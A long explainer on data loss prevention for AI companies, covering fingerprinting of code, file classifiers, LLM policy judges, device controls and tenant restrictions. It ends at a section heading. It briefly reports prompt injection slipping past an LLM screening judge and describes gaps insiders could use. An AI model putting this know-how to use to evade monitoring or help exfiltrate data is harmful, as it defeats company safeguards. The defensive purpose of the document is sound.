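An inspection engine is the part of DLP software that reads outgoing content and compares it with material the company wants to keep in. It runs on the user's laptop or on the proxy that decrypts web traffic. It identifies the file type, unpacks any archive, extracts the text and then applies its checks, usually the fastest first, because someone is waiting for the upload to finish. *Fast And Accurate Text Content File Type Identification* (Nandan, Brautbar and Raff, 2026), a paper from the security company CrowdStrike, warns that users and administrators may turn the check off if identifying a file takes more than a few milliseconds.

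### Keywords, exact hashes and exact-match databases

The simplest check searches for particular words and patterns. Keywords can match project codenames, the names of internal software packages or the copyright notice at the top of a file. Patterns, also called regular expressions, match text with a fixed form, such as an access key that always has the same prefix and length.

Pattern matching is fast but finds only text with a fixed form. In *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model*, Dobrovolskyi (2026) ran 48 patterns on 1,000 synthetic documents at 0.2 milliseconds each. The patterns correctly classified 84 percent of the documents containing passwords or keys, but none of the 100 confidential documents. A company could add patterns for its own codenames, but a codename that appears in every meeting invitation would cause constant false alarms.

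Source code has no fixed form, as Netskope's *The Importance of a Machine Learning-Based Source Code Classifier* points out, though Netskope sells such a classifier. *Magika* (Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from `file`, a decades-old program that identifies file types by their patterns. It recognised one line of JavaScript only when there were no spaces around the equals sign.

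An exact hash is a number, a few dozen bytes long, computed from a whole file. Matching outgoing files by hash almost never causes a false alarm, and it detects a file that a careless employee attaches unchanged. But adding a single comment changes the hash, so the edited file no longer matches.

An exact-match database stores hashes of individual values from a table, such as customer records, and the engine raises an alert when several values from the same row appear together. Broadcom's *Symantec Data Loss Prevention (DLP)* calls this the most accurate form of detection and the most complex to set up and maintain. An AI company could load its access keys or the settings of its training runs into such a database. The engine would then flag an email that gave one run's learning rate, batch size and data mix, but not the code that uses those settings.

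### Winnowing

People often copy only part of a file, for example by pasting one function into an email. To recognise the copied part, the engine needs a fingerprint of the file, which is a set of short hashes computed from pieces of it. *Winnowing* (Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, 2003) describes a way to choose these hashes so that the engine always detects a copied passage above a certain length.

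The engine first removes differences that don't matter, such as those in spacing and capitalisation. It then hashes every run of k characters. With k = 3, the word "train" gives the runs "tra", "rai" and "ain". A file has almost as many runs as characters, so storing a 64-bit hash of each would take about eight times as much space as the text.

To save space, the engine slides a window of w hashes along the full list and keeps only the smallest hash in each window, or the rightmost one if there is a tie. Overlapping windows often have the same minimum, so the engine keeps few hashes. It does this in advance for the company's files and again for each outgoing file, then finds the hashes that are in both sets.

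shortest shared run that always matches = w + k − 1

expected share of hashes kept = 2 ÷ (w + 1)

The guarantee holds because a shared run of w + k − 1 characters contains w consecutive hashes, enough to fill a window. The engine's choice of hash depends only on the hashes in the window, so it keeps the same hash from both copies even if somebody has moved the passage or added text before it.

The second formula comes from comparing two neighbouring windows, which together contain w + 1 hashes. Moving from one window to the next adds a new hash to the fingerprint only if the smallest of the w + 1 hashes is the first or last. If the hashes are random, the probability of this is 2 ÷ (w + 1). Schleimer and colleagues also prove that no method that chooses from each window in this way can keep less than 1.5 ÷ (w + 1) of the hashes.

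A test of the method on 500,000 web pages used k = 50 and w = 100, so any shared run of 149 characters would match. The method kept 1.986 percent of the hashes, compared with a predicted 1.980 percent. An older method keeps every hash divisible by a fixed number, such as 50. The older method stored about as many hashes but left one stretch of nearly 30,000 characters without any, so it would have missed a copy of anything in that stretch.

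With the same settings, a 1 GB repository of plain text would give about 20 million hashes, or 160 MB at 8 bytes each. The engine also needs to store where each hash came from.

### A line of code and its disguised copy

Suppose a training program contains the line `loss = ce + beta * kl`, which adds a weighted penalty to a measure of the model's error. A thief renames the variables, and the line becomes `cost = nll + w * div`.

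A simple hash that can be checked by hand numbers the letters from a = 1 to z = 26 and assigns 27 to `=`, 28 to `+`, 29 to `*` and 30 to a capital `V`. With k = 3, the hash is the remainder after dividing (3 × first + 10 × second + third) by 97. For "los", the sum is 36 + 150 + 19 = 205, which leaves a remainder of 11. With w = 4, any run of six characters that two texts share must produce a match.

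| Version | Text without spaces | Hashes in order | Hashes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's line | `loss=ce+beta*kl` | 11 60 80 39 19 87 6 12 76 22 2 13 15 | 11, 19, 6, 2 |
| Renamed copy | `cost=nll+w*div` | 81 61 90 53 39 77 87 48 52 72 39 27 | 53, 39, 48, 39, 27 |
| Either line, normalised | `V=V+V*V` | 2 21 12 25 22 | 2, 12 |

In the company's line, the first window contains 11, 60, 80 and 39, so the engine keeps 11. The next contains 60, 80, 39 and 19, so it keeps 19. The ten windows give four different hashes. If someone pastes the line unchanged into another file, the engine will find all four there.

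The renamed copy has none of the four, so the engine misses it. The value 39 does appear in both lists of hashes, but only because a hash with 97 possible values often gives different runs the same number. Schleimer and colleagues used 64-bit hashes to avoid such collisions.

Normalising the code first lets the engine match it even after variables are renamed. The engine replaces every variable name with `V`, so both lines become `V=V+V*V` and have identical fingerprints. However, `total = price + tax * rate` also produces that fingerprint. The engine therefore needs to fingerprint longer runs of normalised code, so that matches are less likely to come from a common way of writing a formula.

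Schleimer and colleagues found that a small increase in k is enough. One of them has run MOSS, a service that detects plagiarism in programming assignments, since 1997. Early versions distinguished between variables, but replacing them all with one constant and increasing k by 1 worked just as well. Users had never reported a false match caused by colliding hashes, and the missed copies they reported were caused by bugs or user errors. MOSS's task is easier than DLP's, though, because it compares answers to the same assignment, where a long match is suspicious on its own, while an engineer may have good reason to send out code that matches the company's.

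### Fingerprints in commercial products

Vendors call this kind of product "indexed document matching". According to Cisco's *Create an Indexed Document Match Identifier*, an administrator runs an indexing program on the company's files. The program extracts the text, computes the hashes and uploads the hashes, so the code itself doesn't have to go to the vendor. Cisco lists source-code repositories among the common uses and lets administrators require a match of 20, 60 or 80 percent.

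Measuring a match as a percentage works better for contracts and forms than for code. If the engine measures how much of the original file has been copied, a 40-line function from a 2,000-line file counts as only 2 percent. If it measures how much of the outgoing file matches, the same function can be a tiny percentage of a long report. For code, it makes more sense to count matching hashes, whatever their share of either file.

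Products also ignore short texts. Broadcom's *Data Loss Prevention IDM policy not doing partial matches* lists minimum lengths of 50 characters for an exact match and 300 for a partial one. Three hundred characters is roughly eight lines of code, enough to contain a useful training trick.

Microsoft designed its document fingerprinting mainly for standard forms. An administrator uploads a blank form of up to 204,800 characters, and the software looks for filled-in copies. Microsoft allows about 100 fingerprints per customer, and the software doesn't check files larger than 4 MB, so the feature can protect a few report templates but not a repository with thousands of files.

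### Telling code from prose

A trained classifier learns the differences between types of text from millions of labelled examples. Code has brackets, operators and indentation in characteristic places, and uses words such as "def" or "return" far more often than prose does. The classifier gives each type a probability and reports the most likely one, or "unknown" if no probability is high enough.

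Google's Magika reads 512 bytes each from the beginning, middle and end of a file, and takes about 6 milliseconds per file. Fratantonio and colleagues trained it on 24 million files of 113 types. CrowdStrike's classifier, Labeler, reads the first and last 4 KB. It splits the text into words and symbols, breaks names like `camelPart` into "camel" and "part", and keeps symbols such as `==`, which many tools for ordinary language discard. Both programs stay fast on large files because they read only samples, but they can miss code elsewhere in a long document.

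Classifiers have the most trouble with mixtures of code and prose. In CrowdStrike's test, both classifiers did worst on plain text files, partly because text files from programming projects often contain commands. Microsoft says its source-code classifier works only when most of the text is code and doesn't detect code "interspersed with plain text". An email that explains a training method and includes ten lines of Python would therefore pass. The classifier's list of 23 languages also leaves out Rust.

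### Telling the company's code from everyone else's

It is harder to tell whether code belongs to the company, because ownership depends on where the code came from rather than how it looks. A company's engineers write in the same languages as other programmers, use the same public libraries and copy examples from the same documentation. A classifier trained on both company and public code could learn to spot internal names and coding style, but renaming and reformatting would remove many of these clues.

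Comparing fingerprints is a more direct way to determine whether code is proprietary. If the classifier identifies a file as code, the engine can look it up in an index of the company's repositories and an index of public code. A match with the company's index alone is strong evidence that the code is proprietary. Code that matches both indexes probably comes from an open-source library. Code that matches neither may be an engineer's private project or company code too new to be indexed, and the engine can't distinguish between them.

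### Language models as judges

A language model can also check outgoing text against a written policy. *PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) uses one to screen prompts before they reach an AI coding assistant. The policy is a 106-line text file that defines eight categories of sensitive material, including proprietary code, and gives 12 examples. The model returns "allow", "block" or "review". Staff can change the rules by editing the text, without retraining the model.

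On 927 synthetic prompts, the system stopped 96.5 percent of the sensitive ones and 3 percent of the harmless ones. With a one-line instruction instead of the policy, the same model stopped only 60 percent of the sensitive prompts. According to the paper's abstract, the policy stopped 86.4 to 96.5 percent with four different models, but the results table lists only 64.1 percent for Llama 3.1 8B.

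The model missed confidential business data that carried no marking, and it wrongly blocked questions about how to replace access keys. Park and colleagues did not test it against a determined attacker. The sender controls the text the model reads and can include instructions meant to mislead it. The test contained some crude attempts of this kind, and two disguised ones got through.

Dobrovolskyi trained an open model with 27 billion weights to run on the company's own machines, because sending documents to an outside provider for checking would itself be a leak. The model wrongly flagged 2 percent of safe documents, while four general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google flagged between 22 and 63 percent. Those four date from 2025, and current models may do better. The trained model reads only the first 6,000 characters of a document and takes more than four seconds. Park and colleagues'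 system usually takes 0.7 seconds. Both are too slow to run on every file, so it makes sense to use such systems only when faster checks are inconclusive.

### Published accuracy

Precision is the share of flagged items that the detector was right to flag, and recall is the share of all the items it should flag that it does flag. F1 combines the two into one number that is high only when both are high. The developers of each tool ran these tests themselves, and Google and CrowdStrike are vendors reporting their own figures.

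| Detector | Test set | Year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magika (Google) | 1.2 million files of 113 types | 2024 | F1 of 99% |
| Labeler (CrowdStrike) | About 975,000 open-source files of 54 types | 2026 | F1 of 98%, against 91% for Magika |
| 48 patterns (Dobrovolskyi) | 1,000 synthetic documents | 2026 | 53% classified correctly |
| Trained language model (Dobrovolskyi) | The same 1,000 documents | 2026 | Precision 95.5%, recall 93.9% |
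| Language model with a policy (Park and colleagues) | 927 synthetic prompts | 2026 | Precision 95.4%, recall 96.5% |

The precision in the last row is calculated from the paper's counts of 355 correct blocks and 17 wrong ones. About 40 percent of the paper's prompts were sensitive. That share would be far smaller in a company's real traffic, so precision would also be far lower.

Magika scored 99 percent in Google's test and 91 percent in CrowdStrike's. The two tests covered different file types and used different versions, so they don't show which classifier would do better on a particular company's traffic, and a security team has to test them on its own files. Confusing two languages also lowers the F1 score, even though that error doesn't matter for a rule that blocks both.

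None of these tests measures how well a detector recognises a company's own code. The file classifiers identify only a file's type. Dobrovolskyi's scheme lists ordinary code under "safe". Park and colleagues' policy has a category for proprietary code, but their test prompts covered credentials, personal data, confidential business information and attempts to manipulate the model.

### What weight files look like

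Weight files are easier to recognise than code because most use one of a few standard formats with distinctive beginnings. A file in the common safetensors format starts with a readable list of the names and dimensions of the model's parts, and a GGUF file starts with the letters "GGUF". These signatures work well on unaltered files, but Nandan and colleagues point out that the signatures are easy to change.

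Entropy measures how unpredictable data is, up to a maximum of 8 bits per byte. Source code has about 5, while tightly packed weights come close to 8. Videos, ZIP archives and encrypted files do too, so high entropy mainly indicates that data isn't readable text.

Size is the strongest signal because it remains after someone renames the file, alters its header or encrypts it. Dobrovolskyi's model takes up about 17 GB at 4 bits per weight and 28 GB at 8 bits, and would still take up 3.4 GB at one bit. Employees send few other files that large, mostly videos, datasets and backups, and the company can require approval for those. The engine should add up what each person sends over days or weeks, since a thief can split a large file into small ones.

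Adapters are hard to recognise by size because they are no larger than a slide deck or a short video, so the engine has to rely on the format or an exact hash. Skyhigh Security's product checks files without text, such as images, only for an exact match with the whole file, according to *About Enhanced Index Document Matching (IDM) Fingerprints*.

A company could also apply winnowing to the bytes of its weight files. If w is a million, the index for a 2 TB model needs only about 4 million hashes, or 64 MB at 16 bytes each, and any unaltered piece slightly longer than 1 MB would match. But storing the weights at a different precision changes nearly every byte, so the fingerprints would no longer match.

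### What recognition misses

All methods that read content fail on encrypted files. Fingerprints also miss passages shorter than the length they are guaranteed to detect, which may include a well-chosen setting only a few characters long.

Rewriting is a bigger problem for code and research notes. Normalisation undoes renaming, but not restructuring or translation into another programming language, and an AI assistant can do either in minutes. A summary of a research note can convey the whole idea without repeating a sentence from the original. *Data loss prevention based on text classification in controlled environments* points out that researchers have done little to test classifiers on text that has been summarised, rewritten or pasted into another document.

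A language model could recognise a rewritten idea if its policy described the idea, but anyone who can read that policy would learn the secret. A company that takes this approach should keep such policies on a few well-protected servers and put only general ones on laptops.

### Files the engine cannot read

The company must also decide how to handle files that the engine can't check, such as password-protected archives, scanned pages, and files that exceed the size limit or crash the software. If it allows them, any informed insider can use them to send data out unchecked, but blocking them would also stop lawyers, recruiters and finance staff from sending files they encrypt for good reasons.

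Park and colleagues block a prompt whenever their system fails or takes longer than ten seconds, because a leak is permanent and a false alarm is only an inconvenience. Software failures can therefore block harmless prompts. Their main model gave badly formatted answers for 93 of the 927 prompts. A backup program could interpret these answers, but without it the system would have blocked about a tenth of all prompts regardless of content.

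If each of 500 employees sends one unreadable file a week and each review takes five minutes, holding them all for review takes more than eight hours of staff time every working day. Deciding by sender and destination takes less staff time. The company can block unreadable files from people who work with its most sensitive code, allow those sent to approved partners such as its law firm, and review the rest.

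### Keeping the index up to date

Computing fingerprints takes little processing power. If 500 engineers each write 200 lines of 40 characters a day, they produce 4 MB of new text and about 80,000 new hashes daily. Even if AI assistants multiply the amount of code by ten, one ordinary computer can keep up.

An index of hashes that the company updates every night misses code written that day, which may include the company's newest ideas, and it never covers experiments that engineers keep on their laptops. The company can update the index whenever someone commits a change to the repository, but it then has to send the new hashes to every device that does the checking. The index also has to keep old hashes, because a thief may have an old copy of the code.

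Products update their indexes differently. Symantec's software reads everything the first time and then indexes only the changes, according to Broadcom's *After an IDM is created, does it recreate the index*. Each new run of Cisco's software overwrites the previous index, so administrators adding files must include the old ones again. Cisco's *Limitations* also gives a limit of 1 GB of indexed text for the whole organisation, all of which the example repository would use. Customers can have the limit raised free of charge.

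### Engineers who contribute to open source

The simplest rule for code is to block every upload of code in any programming language the company uses. Nandan and colleagues mention this as one purpose of their classifier. The rule needs no index, but it also stops engineers from fixing bugs in public libraries, asking for help on forums and sending examples to suppliers. An AI company depends on many of those libraries, and if it can't contribute a fix, it has to maintain its own modified copy.

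Fingerprints cause fewer interruptions, but they produce false alarms because company repositories are full of open-source code. Schleimer and colleagues deal with a similar problem in MOSS, where every student's work includes text supplied by the teacher. They fingerprint that text separately and discard any match with it. A company can do the same with the public libraries it uses. Symantec's software has a file for permitted text, and Broadcom's article *IDM incidents are created on whitelisted text* explains how to lower the minimum length for this text so that it can include short passages such as licence notices.

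Such exclusions can hide valuable changes. Suppose an engineer improves a public library by altering two lines of a 1,000-line file. After the engine discards the matches with the public version, only those two lines remain, and they may be too short to match anything. Also, if the company automatically excludes everything it finds on public sites, code that somebody has leaked there will no longer trigger an alert.

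Engineers who frequently contribute code need a regular way to publish it. They can put code intended for release into a separate repository, where a colleague reviews it and the engine checks it against the index. After approval, the company adds the code's fingerprints to the list of permitted code. The review delays each contribution, but engineers don't have to dispute a blocked upload every time they fix a bug.

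## Controlling USB drives, clipboards, printing and sync on laptops

A proxy can inspect only network traffic, so it can't detect a copy to a USB drive. To control such copies, a company installs an endpoint agent, a program on each laptop that can block certain actions before the operating system carries them out.

When an engineer drags a source file onto a USB drive, the file manager sends the operating system a request to create the file there. The DLP agent intercepts the request, identifies the destination as a removable drive and checks the file's label or contents. It then allows the copy, blocks it or warns the engineer. According to Microsoft's *Learn about Endpoint data loss prevention*, the log entry for a USB copy includes the user, the file's name, size and hash, the program that made the copy, and the drive's maker, model and serial number. Investigators can use these entries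 to work out which files the user copied and to which drive.

### Rules for USB devices

A USB device reports its class, such as storage or keyboard, along with its maker, model and often a serial number. Device control software uses these details to allow or block the device on a laptop.

A rule that blocks the whole USB storage class is easy to maintain. A list of allowed serial numbers is more flexible because it can admit only the drives the company has issued. But Arctic Wolf's *Device policy* warns that some manufacturers don't use serial numbers and others give several products the same one. Trend Micro's software therefore grants an exception only if the vendor, model and serial number all match. Even a full match doesn't prove which device it is, because the device reports these details itself and a modified device can report false ones.

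Rules can also treat reading and writing separately, so that an engineer can open a supplier's files from a drive but can't copy anything to it. According to Iru, which sells device-management software, the "read only" setting built into macOS 15 instead accepts only drives that are already read-only and refuses ordinary writable drives, even for reading.

Some products instead limit how much data users can copy. Ivanti's *Learn Device Control Concepts and Policy Features* gives the example of letting users copy less than a gigabyte a day to external hard drives. At that rate, copying a 2 TB model would take more than five years and copying the 1 GB repository a little over a day, but the limit wouldn't delay copying a research note.

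A rule can also cover more or fewer devices than administrators expect. Microsoft's device control for Windows, which doesn't run on servers, treats a device as removable storage only if it appears as a disk. Phones are in a separate class. Some devices appear under two classes and work only if the company allows both. Setting the default to "deny" also blocks printers, unless another rule allows them.

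### Clipboard, printing, screenshots and sync

An agent can check the clipboard when someone copies text or when they paste it. Checking at copying suits office documents better than code. Microsoft's software lets people copy and paste within a protected Word file but not from it into an unprotected one. In Notepad, or any other program outside Microsoft Office, it blocks every copy from a protected file. An engineer with a protected source file open in a code editor therefore couldn't copy a line to elsewhere in the same file.

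Printing rules can depend on the document or the printer, for example by allowing only company printers. Having to print slows a thief about as much as having to page through a remote workspace. The repository would take 500 packs of paper, but the research note takes only 13 pages.

A company can turn off the laptop's screenshot function, and some programs can make their windows appear blank in screenshots. Microsoft doesn't list screenshots among the activities its agent controls, but the agent can read text in saved images if an administrator turns on text recognition. These controls don't stop someone from photographing the screen with a phone.

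AirDrop, Apple's wireless file sharing, sends files directly to a nearby device. Symantec's *Enable AirDrop monitoring on Mac computers using DLP Endpoint Prevent* explains how to monitor AirDrop's background program and the files it opens. Turning AirDrop off is simpler. Macs have other built-in features that can move data to another device. Apple lets companies prevent a Mac from mirroring an iPhone. IBM's device-management software can disable Universal Control, which shares a keyboard and mouse between Apple devices. It can also stop users from changing the settings of Time Machine, Apple's backup program. An employee who backs up a work laptop to a drive at home may copy every repository on it without meaning to steal anything.

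A sync client uploads whatever someone puts in a chosen folder. Proofpoint's *ITM / Endpoint DLP Exit / Entry Points* lists that folder as an exit point. An agent can block copies into the folder or stop the client from opening protected files. Restricting the client is safer because the rule still applies if the user chooses a different folder.

### Windows, macOS and Linux

| Route or file type | Windows | macOS | Linux |
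|---|---|---|---|
| USB drives | Rules by class, model or serial number | Built-in rule from macOS 15; agents add finer ones | The kernel can refuse devices nobody has approved |
| Network drives | Agent can check copies | Built-in rule from macOS 15; agent can check copies | Depends on the agent and the user's rights |
| Pasting into a browser | Microsoft's agent can check the text | Not supported by Microsoft's agent | No Microsoft endpoint DLP |
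| Copying to a remote desktop | Microsoft's agent can block it | Not supported by Microsoft's agent | No Microsoft endpoint DLP |
| ZIP and similar archives | On Microsoft's list of monitored files | Not on the list | No Microsoft endpoint DLP |

Microsoft's list of monitored files includes C, C++ and Java but not Python, the main language of AI research. Such lists change between versions, so security teams should test the agent on their own code before relying on it.

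Operating system updates can also break controls. Microsoft reported that a change in macOS 14.3.1, released in 2024, impaired its agent's ability to block Bluetooth devices. Upgrades to two versions of macOS could remove the agent's permission to read the whole disk. Trying to copy a harmless test file by each blocked route after every update would reveal such failures.

Linux is harder to cover because there are many versions of it. On older desktops that use the X11 display system, any program can read the clipboard and capture the screen. Newer desktops mostly use Wayland, which separates programs from one another, so the agent needs a different method for each display system. A kernel update can also stop the agent from loading.

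Administrator rights are a bigger weakness on any system. Someone with them can stop the agent or change its rules, and engineers on Linux workstations often need them to install chip drivers and run containers. At level 3, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want administrators of sensitive systems to get their rights for a limited time and a stated task, with their actions logged. A company can apply the same rule to workstations and refuse repository access to any machine whose agent has stopped reporting. It can also move Linux work to remote workspaces and give engineers locked-down laptops.

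### A blocked drive and a network device at Intel

Intel sued a former software engineer over trade secrets on 31 October 2025 in federal court in western Washington (Law360, *Intel Corporation v. Luo*, 2025). According to Security Boulevard's *Intel Sues Ex-Employee It Claims Stole 18,000 Company Files* (2025), Intel told the engineer on 7 July that his job would end on 31 July. Intel alleges that on 23 July he tried to copy a file from his work laptop to an external hard drive, but the company's controls blocked him. Five days later, Intel alleges, he connected a network-attached storage device, a small file server for a home or office, and over four days copied nearly 18,000 files from his laptop and Intel accounts. Many of the files were confidential or "Intel Top Secret", according to the company.

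These are Intel's allegations. In March 2026 the engineer asked the court to dismiss the case, saying he hadn't been properly notified of it and had responded promptly once he knew (Lidgett, 2026, *Former Intel Engineer Fights Trade Secret Suit*).

The published accounts don't explain why the second attempt worked. A likely reason is that a laptop treats network storage as a shared folder on a server rather than as a removable drive. Microsoft's software has separate rules for copying to USB devices and to network shares, and macOS 15 has separate settings for external and network volumes. A company that restricts only USB devices therefore still allows copying to network shares. Microsoft also warns that USB drives count as network shares on virtual desktops, so a rule for USB copies alone would miss them there.

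Blocking one route leaves a person's reason for taking the files intact and prompts them to look for another route. A company should therefore close USB drives, phones, network shares, local wireless sharing and personal sync folders together. It should also treat a blocked copy as information about the person who tried it. ITPro's *Laid off Intel engineer accused of stealing 18,000 files* reports that the engineer's first attempt raised no red flags, although this may be the outlet's own interpretation. If it did go unnoticed, Intel lost five days when it could have spoken to him or reduced his access.

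Intel says it detected the large transfer and opened an investigation. It then spent three months trying to reach the engineer before suing for $250,000 and the return of its information. Detecting a transfer after the copy is complete can help in court, but it doesn't recover the files.

### RAND's level 3 and Anthropic's allow-list

Level 3 of Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' scheme bans USB drives and similar media on any system that handles insights, except under tightly controlled and monitored exceptions. Companies also disable unused ports and limit screenshots, printing and copying from the clipboard to programs or devices they don't manage. They periodically inspect some laptops and may take them apart to look for hidden radios or storage. Level 4 bans all external devices from secure research areas.

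A company can't enforce any of these rules on a laptop it doesn't control, which is a good reason for level 3's ban on personal devices. xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that two engineers had copied xAI's source code to personal devices before leaving for OpenAI. The Daily Journal quotes the judge as finding no indication that OpenAI had told or encouraged them to do it. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that the judge dismissed the suit for a second time in June 2026 and didn't allow xAI to amend it again. A company whose code ends up on a personal device may therefore get nothing from the employee's next employer.

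In May 2025, Anthropic announced an allow-listing system that lets its laptops run only approved programs. Anthropic says that this system, together with software that detects attacks on laptops, blocks "less sophisticated malware". It doesn't claim that the system stops employees from copying files.

An allow-list can keep an unapproved sync client or file-transfer tool from starting. It can't stop someone from copying files with the file manager, which has to be allowed because every laptop needs it. An allow-list is also harder to apply to engineers than to other staff, because engineers frequently compile new programs and run scripts through interpreters such as Python. Approving an interpreter in effect approves any script it can run, unless the company checks scripts separately.

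### From logging to blocking

Microsoft's software can respond to most activities in three ways: "audit" only records them, "block with override" warns the user but lets them proceed, and "block" stops them. A company can start its rules on "audit", move them through the other two settings in that order, and add exceptions once blocking starts.

| Stage | Choice for the company | Sign that it has gone wrong |
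|---|---|---|
| Log only | Which routes and teams to record, and for how long | Some laptops send no events, or nobody reads the events that arrive |
| Warn | Whether people must give a reason to continue | Almost everyone continues, with the same few words as a reason |
| Block | Which routes to close, and what happens if a check fails | Blocked USB copies fall while copies to network drives rise |
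| Exceptions that expire | Who approves them, for which device and for how many days | Managers renew most of them without asking why |

The logging stage should last at least a month, so that it includes monthly backups and product demonstrations. Its main purpose is to find legitimate work that a block would interrupt. It gives no protection against a theft in progress unless someone responds to the log.

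A determined thief can click through a warning, although the reason they type to dismiss it may later serve as evidence. When someone receives notice, the company can apply the full set of blocks to their laptop the same day, and it makes no sense to wait for the later stages.

At the blocking stage, the company has to decide what the agent does with a file it hasn't checked yet. Microsoft's software can hold back such files until the check finishes, which protects new code but interrupts work if the checking service is slow. On an offline Windows laptop, existing rules still apply to files the software has already classified, but the security team sees the events only when the laptop reconnects. Microsoft doesn't support this offline protection on Macs.

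An exception should specify a person, a device and an end date. Withdrawing an exception may not end it at once, because Microsoft says policy changes generally take about an hour to reach its systems and changes to authorised groups take 24 hours.

### The effect on weights and on code

If the company keeps weights only on servers, blocking USB drives on laptops adds little protection for large models beyond catching stray copies. The data centre needs its own measures, such as locked racks and disabled ports, because someone could copy a 2 TB model to a portable drive in about 33 minutes at 1 GB a second.

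Blocking matters more for code because nearly every engineer's laptop has a working copy. Copying the 1 GB repository to the same drive could take a second. Blocking stops careless copying and makes a hurried thief try something else, which gives the company another chance to notice. Blocking alone can't contain the code, since the engineer can still try a browser upload or photograph the most valuable lines.

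On-device teams, which build small models for phones or robots, have to put weights on test hardware. At 1 GB per second, a 16 GB model would take 16 seconds to copy to a USB drive, and an adapter would take less than one. These teams need the strictest device lists, but they also need the most exceptions.

### What the rules interrupt

Hardware and robotics engineers connect circuit boards, debugging tools and sensors all day. Some boards appear as a USB disk when an engineer installs new software on them, so a ban on removable storage blocks them too. Cheap boards may have no unique serial number, so an exception for one must cover every board of that type. Robots record large amounts of camera data, which staff may carry to the office on a drive. A company can give these teams separate lab computers that hold only finished test software, so permitted devices never connect to a laptop with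 the full repository.

On-device teams install test versions on phones by cable. That connection may also transfer other files, so blocking ordinary file transfer to phones doesn't necessarily prevent copying this way. Dedicated test phones that stay in the lab are easier to control than employees' own phones.

Accessibility tools need some of the access that these rules restrict. A screen reader has to read text from other programs, a magnifier may need to capture the screen, and a braille display connects by USB or Bluetooth. The company should test and approve these tools before it starts blocking, so that no employee loses the use of a computer while waiting for an exception. Some settings reduce the risk without removing the tool. For example, Apple lets companies force Macs with Apple chips to process dictation on the device, so that no speech goes to Apple's servers.

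Checks on copying between a terminal and a browser interrupt engineers most often. Engineers paste error messages into search engines and commands from documentation into the terminal. Terminal text often has no source file with a label the agent can check, so the agent has to inspect the text itself. If 500 engineers each paste into a browser 40 times a day and the check wrongly stops 1 percent of those pastes, that is 200 interruptions a day. It is better to let engineers copy freely, allow pasting into approved sites, and check only longer passages pasted into other sites.

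### Measuring a USB ban

RAND's ban on removable media is based on expert judgement, and the product manuals from Microsoft, Apple and other vendors describe only settings. Neither source reports a measured change in thefts or workload that a company could use to justify a ban.

A company can measure part of the effect by comparing the number of copies made during the logging stage with the number made in the months after blocking starts. It should count copies by every route, because a fall in USB copies may only mean people have switched to network drives. It should also record how many exceptions staff request and how long each takes to resolve.

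Thefts are too rare for a short before-and-after comparison to show whether a control works. If a company averages one theft every two years, and thefts occur independently, it has a 61 percent chance of going a year without one even if it changes nothing. It would need about six years without a theft before chance became an unlikely explanation, and by then it would have changed many other controls too.

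## Stopping uploads to personal cloud and AI accounts

A company that keeps its documents in Google Drive has to let its laptops connect to it. An employee's personal Drive is at the same web address, so a filter that checks only addresses must allow both or block both. Company mail, code hosts such as GitHub, and AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude pose the same problem. Separating company accounts from personal ones requires checking which account is signed in.

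### How a tenant restriction works

A tenant is one organisation's separate area within a cloud service. A tenant restriction lets employees sign in to the company's tenant but not to personal accounts or other organisations' tenants. The company chooses which tenants to permit, and the cloud service blocks sign-ins to the others.

Suppose an engineer tries to sign in to Claude on a work laptop with a personal account. The laptop sends the request through the company's proxy, which decrypts it and adds a header, an extra line of information containing the ID of the company's Anthropic organisation. Anthropic's server checks the account against that ID and returns an error because they don't match. According to Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions*, the check covers the website, the desktop app and programs that connect with an API key, which is a password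 for software. A coding tool that uses an engineer's personal key therefore gets the same error.

The proxy must also delete any header of the same name that the laptop sends, because otherwise a program on the laptop could supply its own list of permitted organisations. Anthropic warns in the documentation for its government product that ordinary traffic still works when a proxy only adds a second header, so administrators may not notice the mistake. They can test for it by setting the proxy's list to a different organisation and sending a request whose own header names the real one. The service should refuse the request.

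A request without the header is unrestricted, so an engineer whose laptop connects from home without the proxy can use any account. The restriction therefore depends on the software that keeps remote laptops connected through the proxy.

### What each service leaves open

Many business services now accept such headers. *Configure Custom Headers* (2026), a page that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, lists Google Workspace, GitHub, Slack, Dropbox, ChatGPT and Claude. Some vendors charge more for this feature. Notion, for example, limits it to its Enterprise plan (*Network control*).

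| Service | What the header names | What remains open on a work laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | The company and its policy | With a proxy alone, anonymous links and sessions copied from another machine |
| Google Workspace | Domains whose accounts may sign in | Pages that need no sign-in |
| GitHub | The company's enterprise account | Connections over SSH, which carry no web headers |
| ChatGPT | Permitted workspaces | Use without an account, unless the company blocks it separately |
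| Claude | Permitted organisations | Any traffic that avoids the proxy |

Checking the sign-in isn't enough. Microsoft's *Set up tenant restrictions v2* distinguishes between protecting the sign-in and protecting the data, and a proxy does only the first. Someone can avoid the sign-in check on a work laptop by signing in at home and copying over the resulting access token, a temporary digital pass. Opening another organisation's shared folder through an anonymous link doesn't require signing in at all.

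To close both gaps, a company can enforce the restriction on its Windows laptops. Microsoft's servers then check each attempt to reach the data. This covers the Edge browser but not Chrome or Firefox, so the company has to stop those browsers from reaching Microsoft's services. Even then, Microsoft doesn't support blocking anonymous access to personal OneDrive accounts, and it advises companies to block the personal OneDrive address at the proxy. Claude's government version checks every request, so it also refuses people who signed in before the restriction began.

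ChatGPT needs two further rules. OpenAI's *Corporate Network Controls in ChatGPT Enterprise* tells administrators to block a separate group of web addresses that serve people who haven't logged in. Programs that use a personal API key also need their own rule, because OpenAI's instructions apply the header only to chatgpt.com and these programs connect to a different address. The desktop and mobile apps reject the proxy's substitute certificate until the company adds its own certificate to their approved lists. A company that doesn't want to do this can block the apps, but that blocks them for company accounts too.

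None of these headers stops an employee from signing in to the company's account and sharing a file through a public link, because that account is permitted. The company has to turn off public links in the service's sharing settings, or at least make them expire.

The employee could also sign in to the company's account from a home computer and download files there. OpenAI's *IP allowlisting for ChatGPT* describes a control that rejects connections to the company's workspace from any network address the company hasn't listed, even if the user has a valid password. A company needs this control as well as a tenant restriction, which only keeps personal accounts off work laptops.

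### Cloud access security brokers

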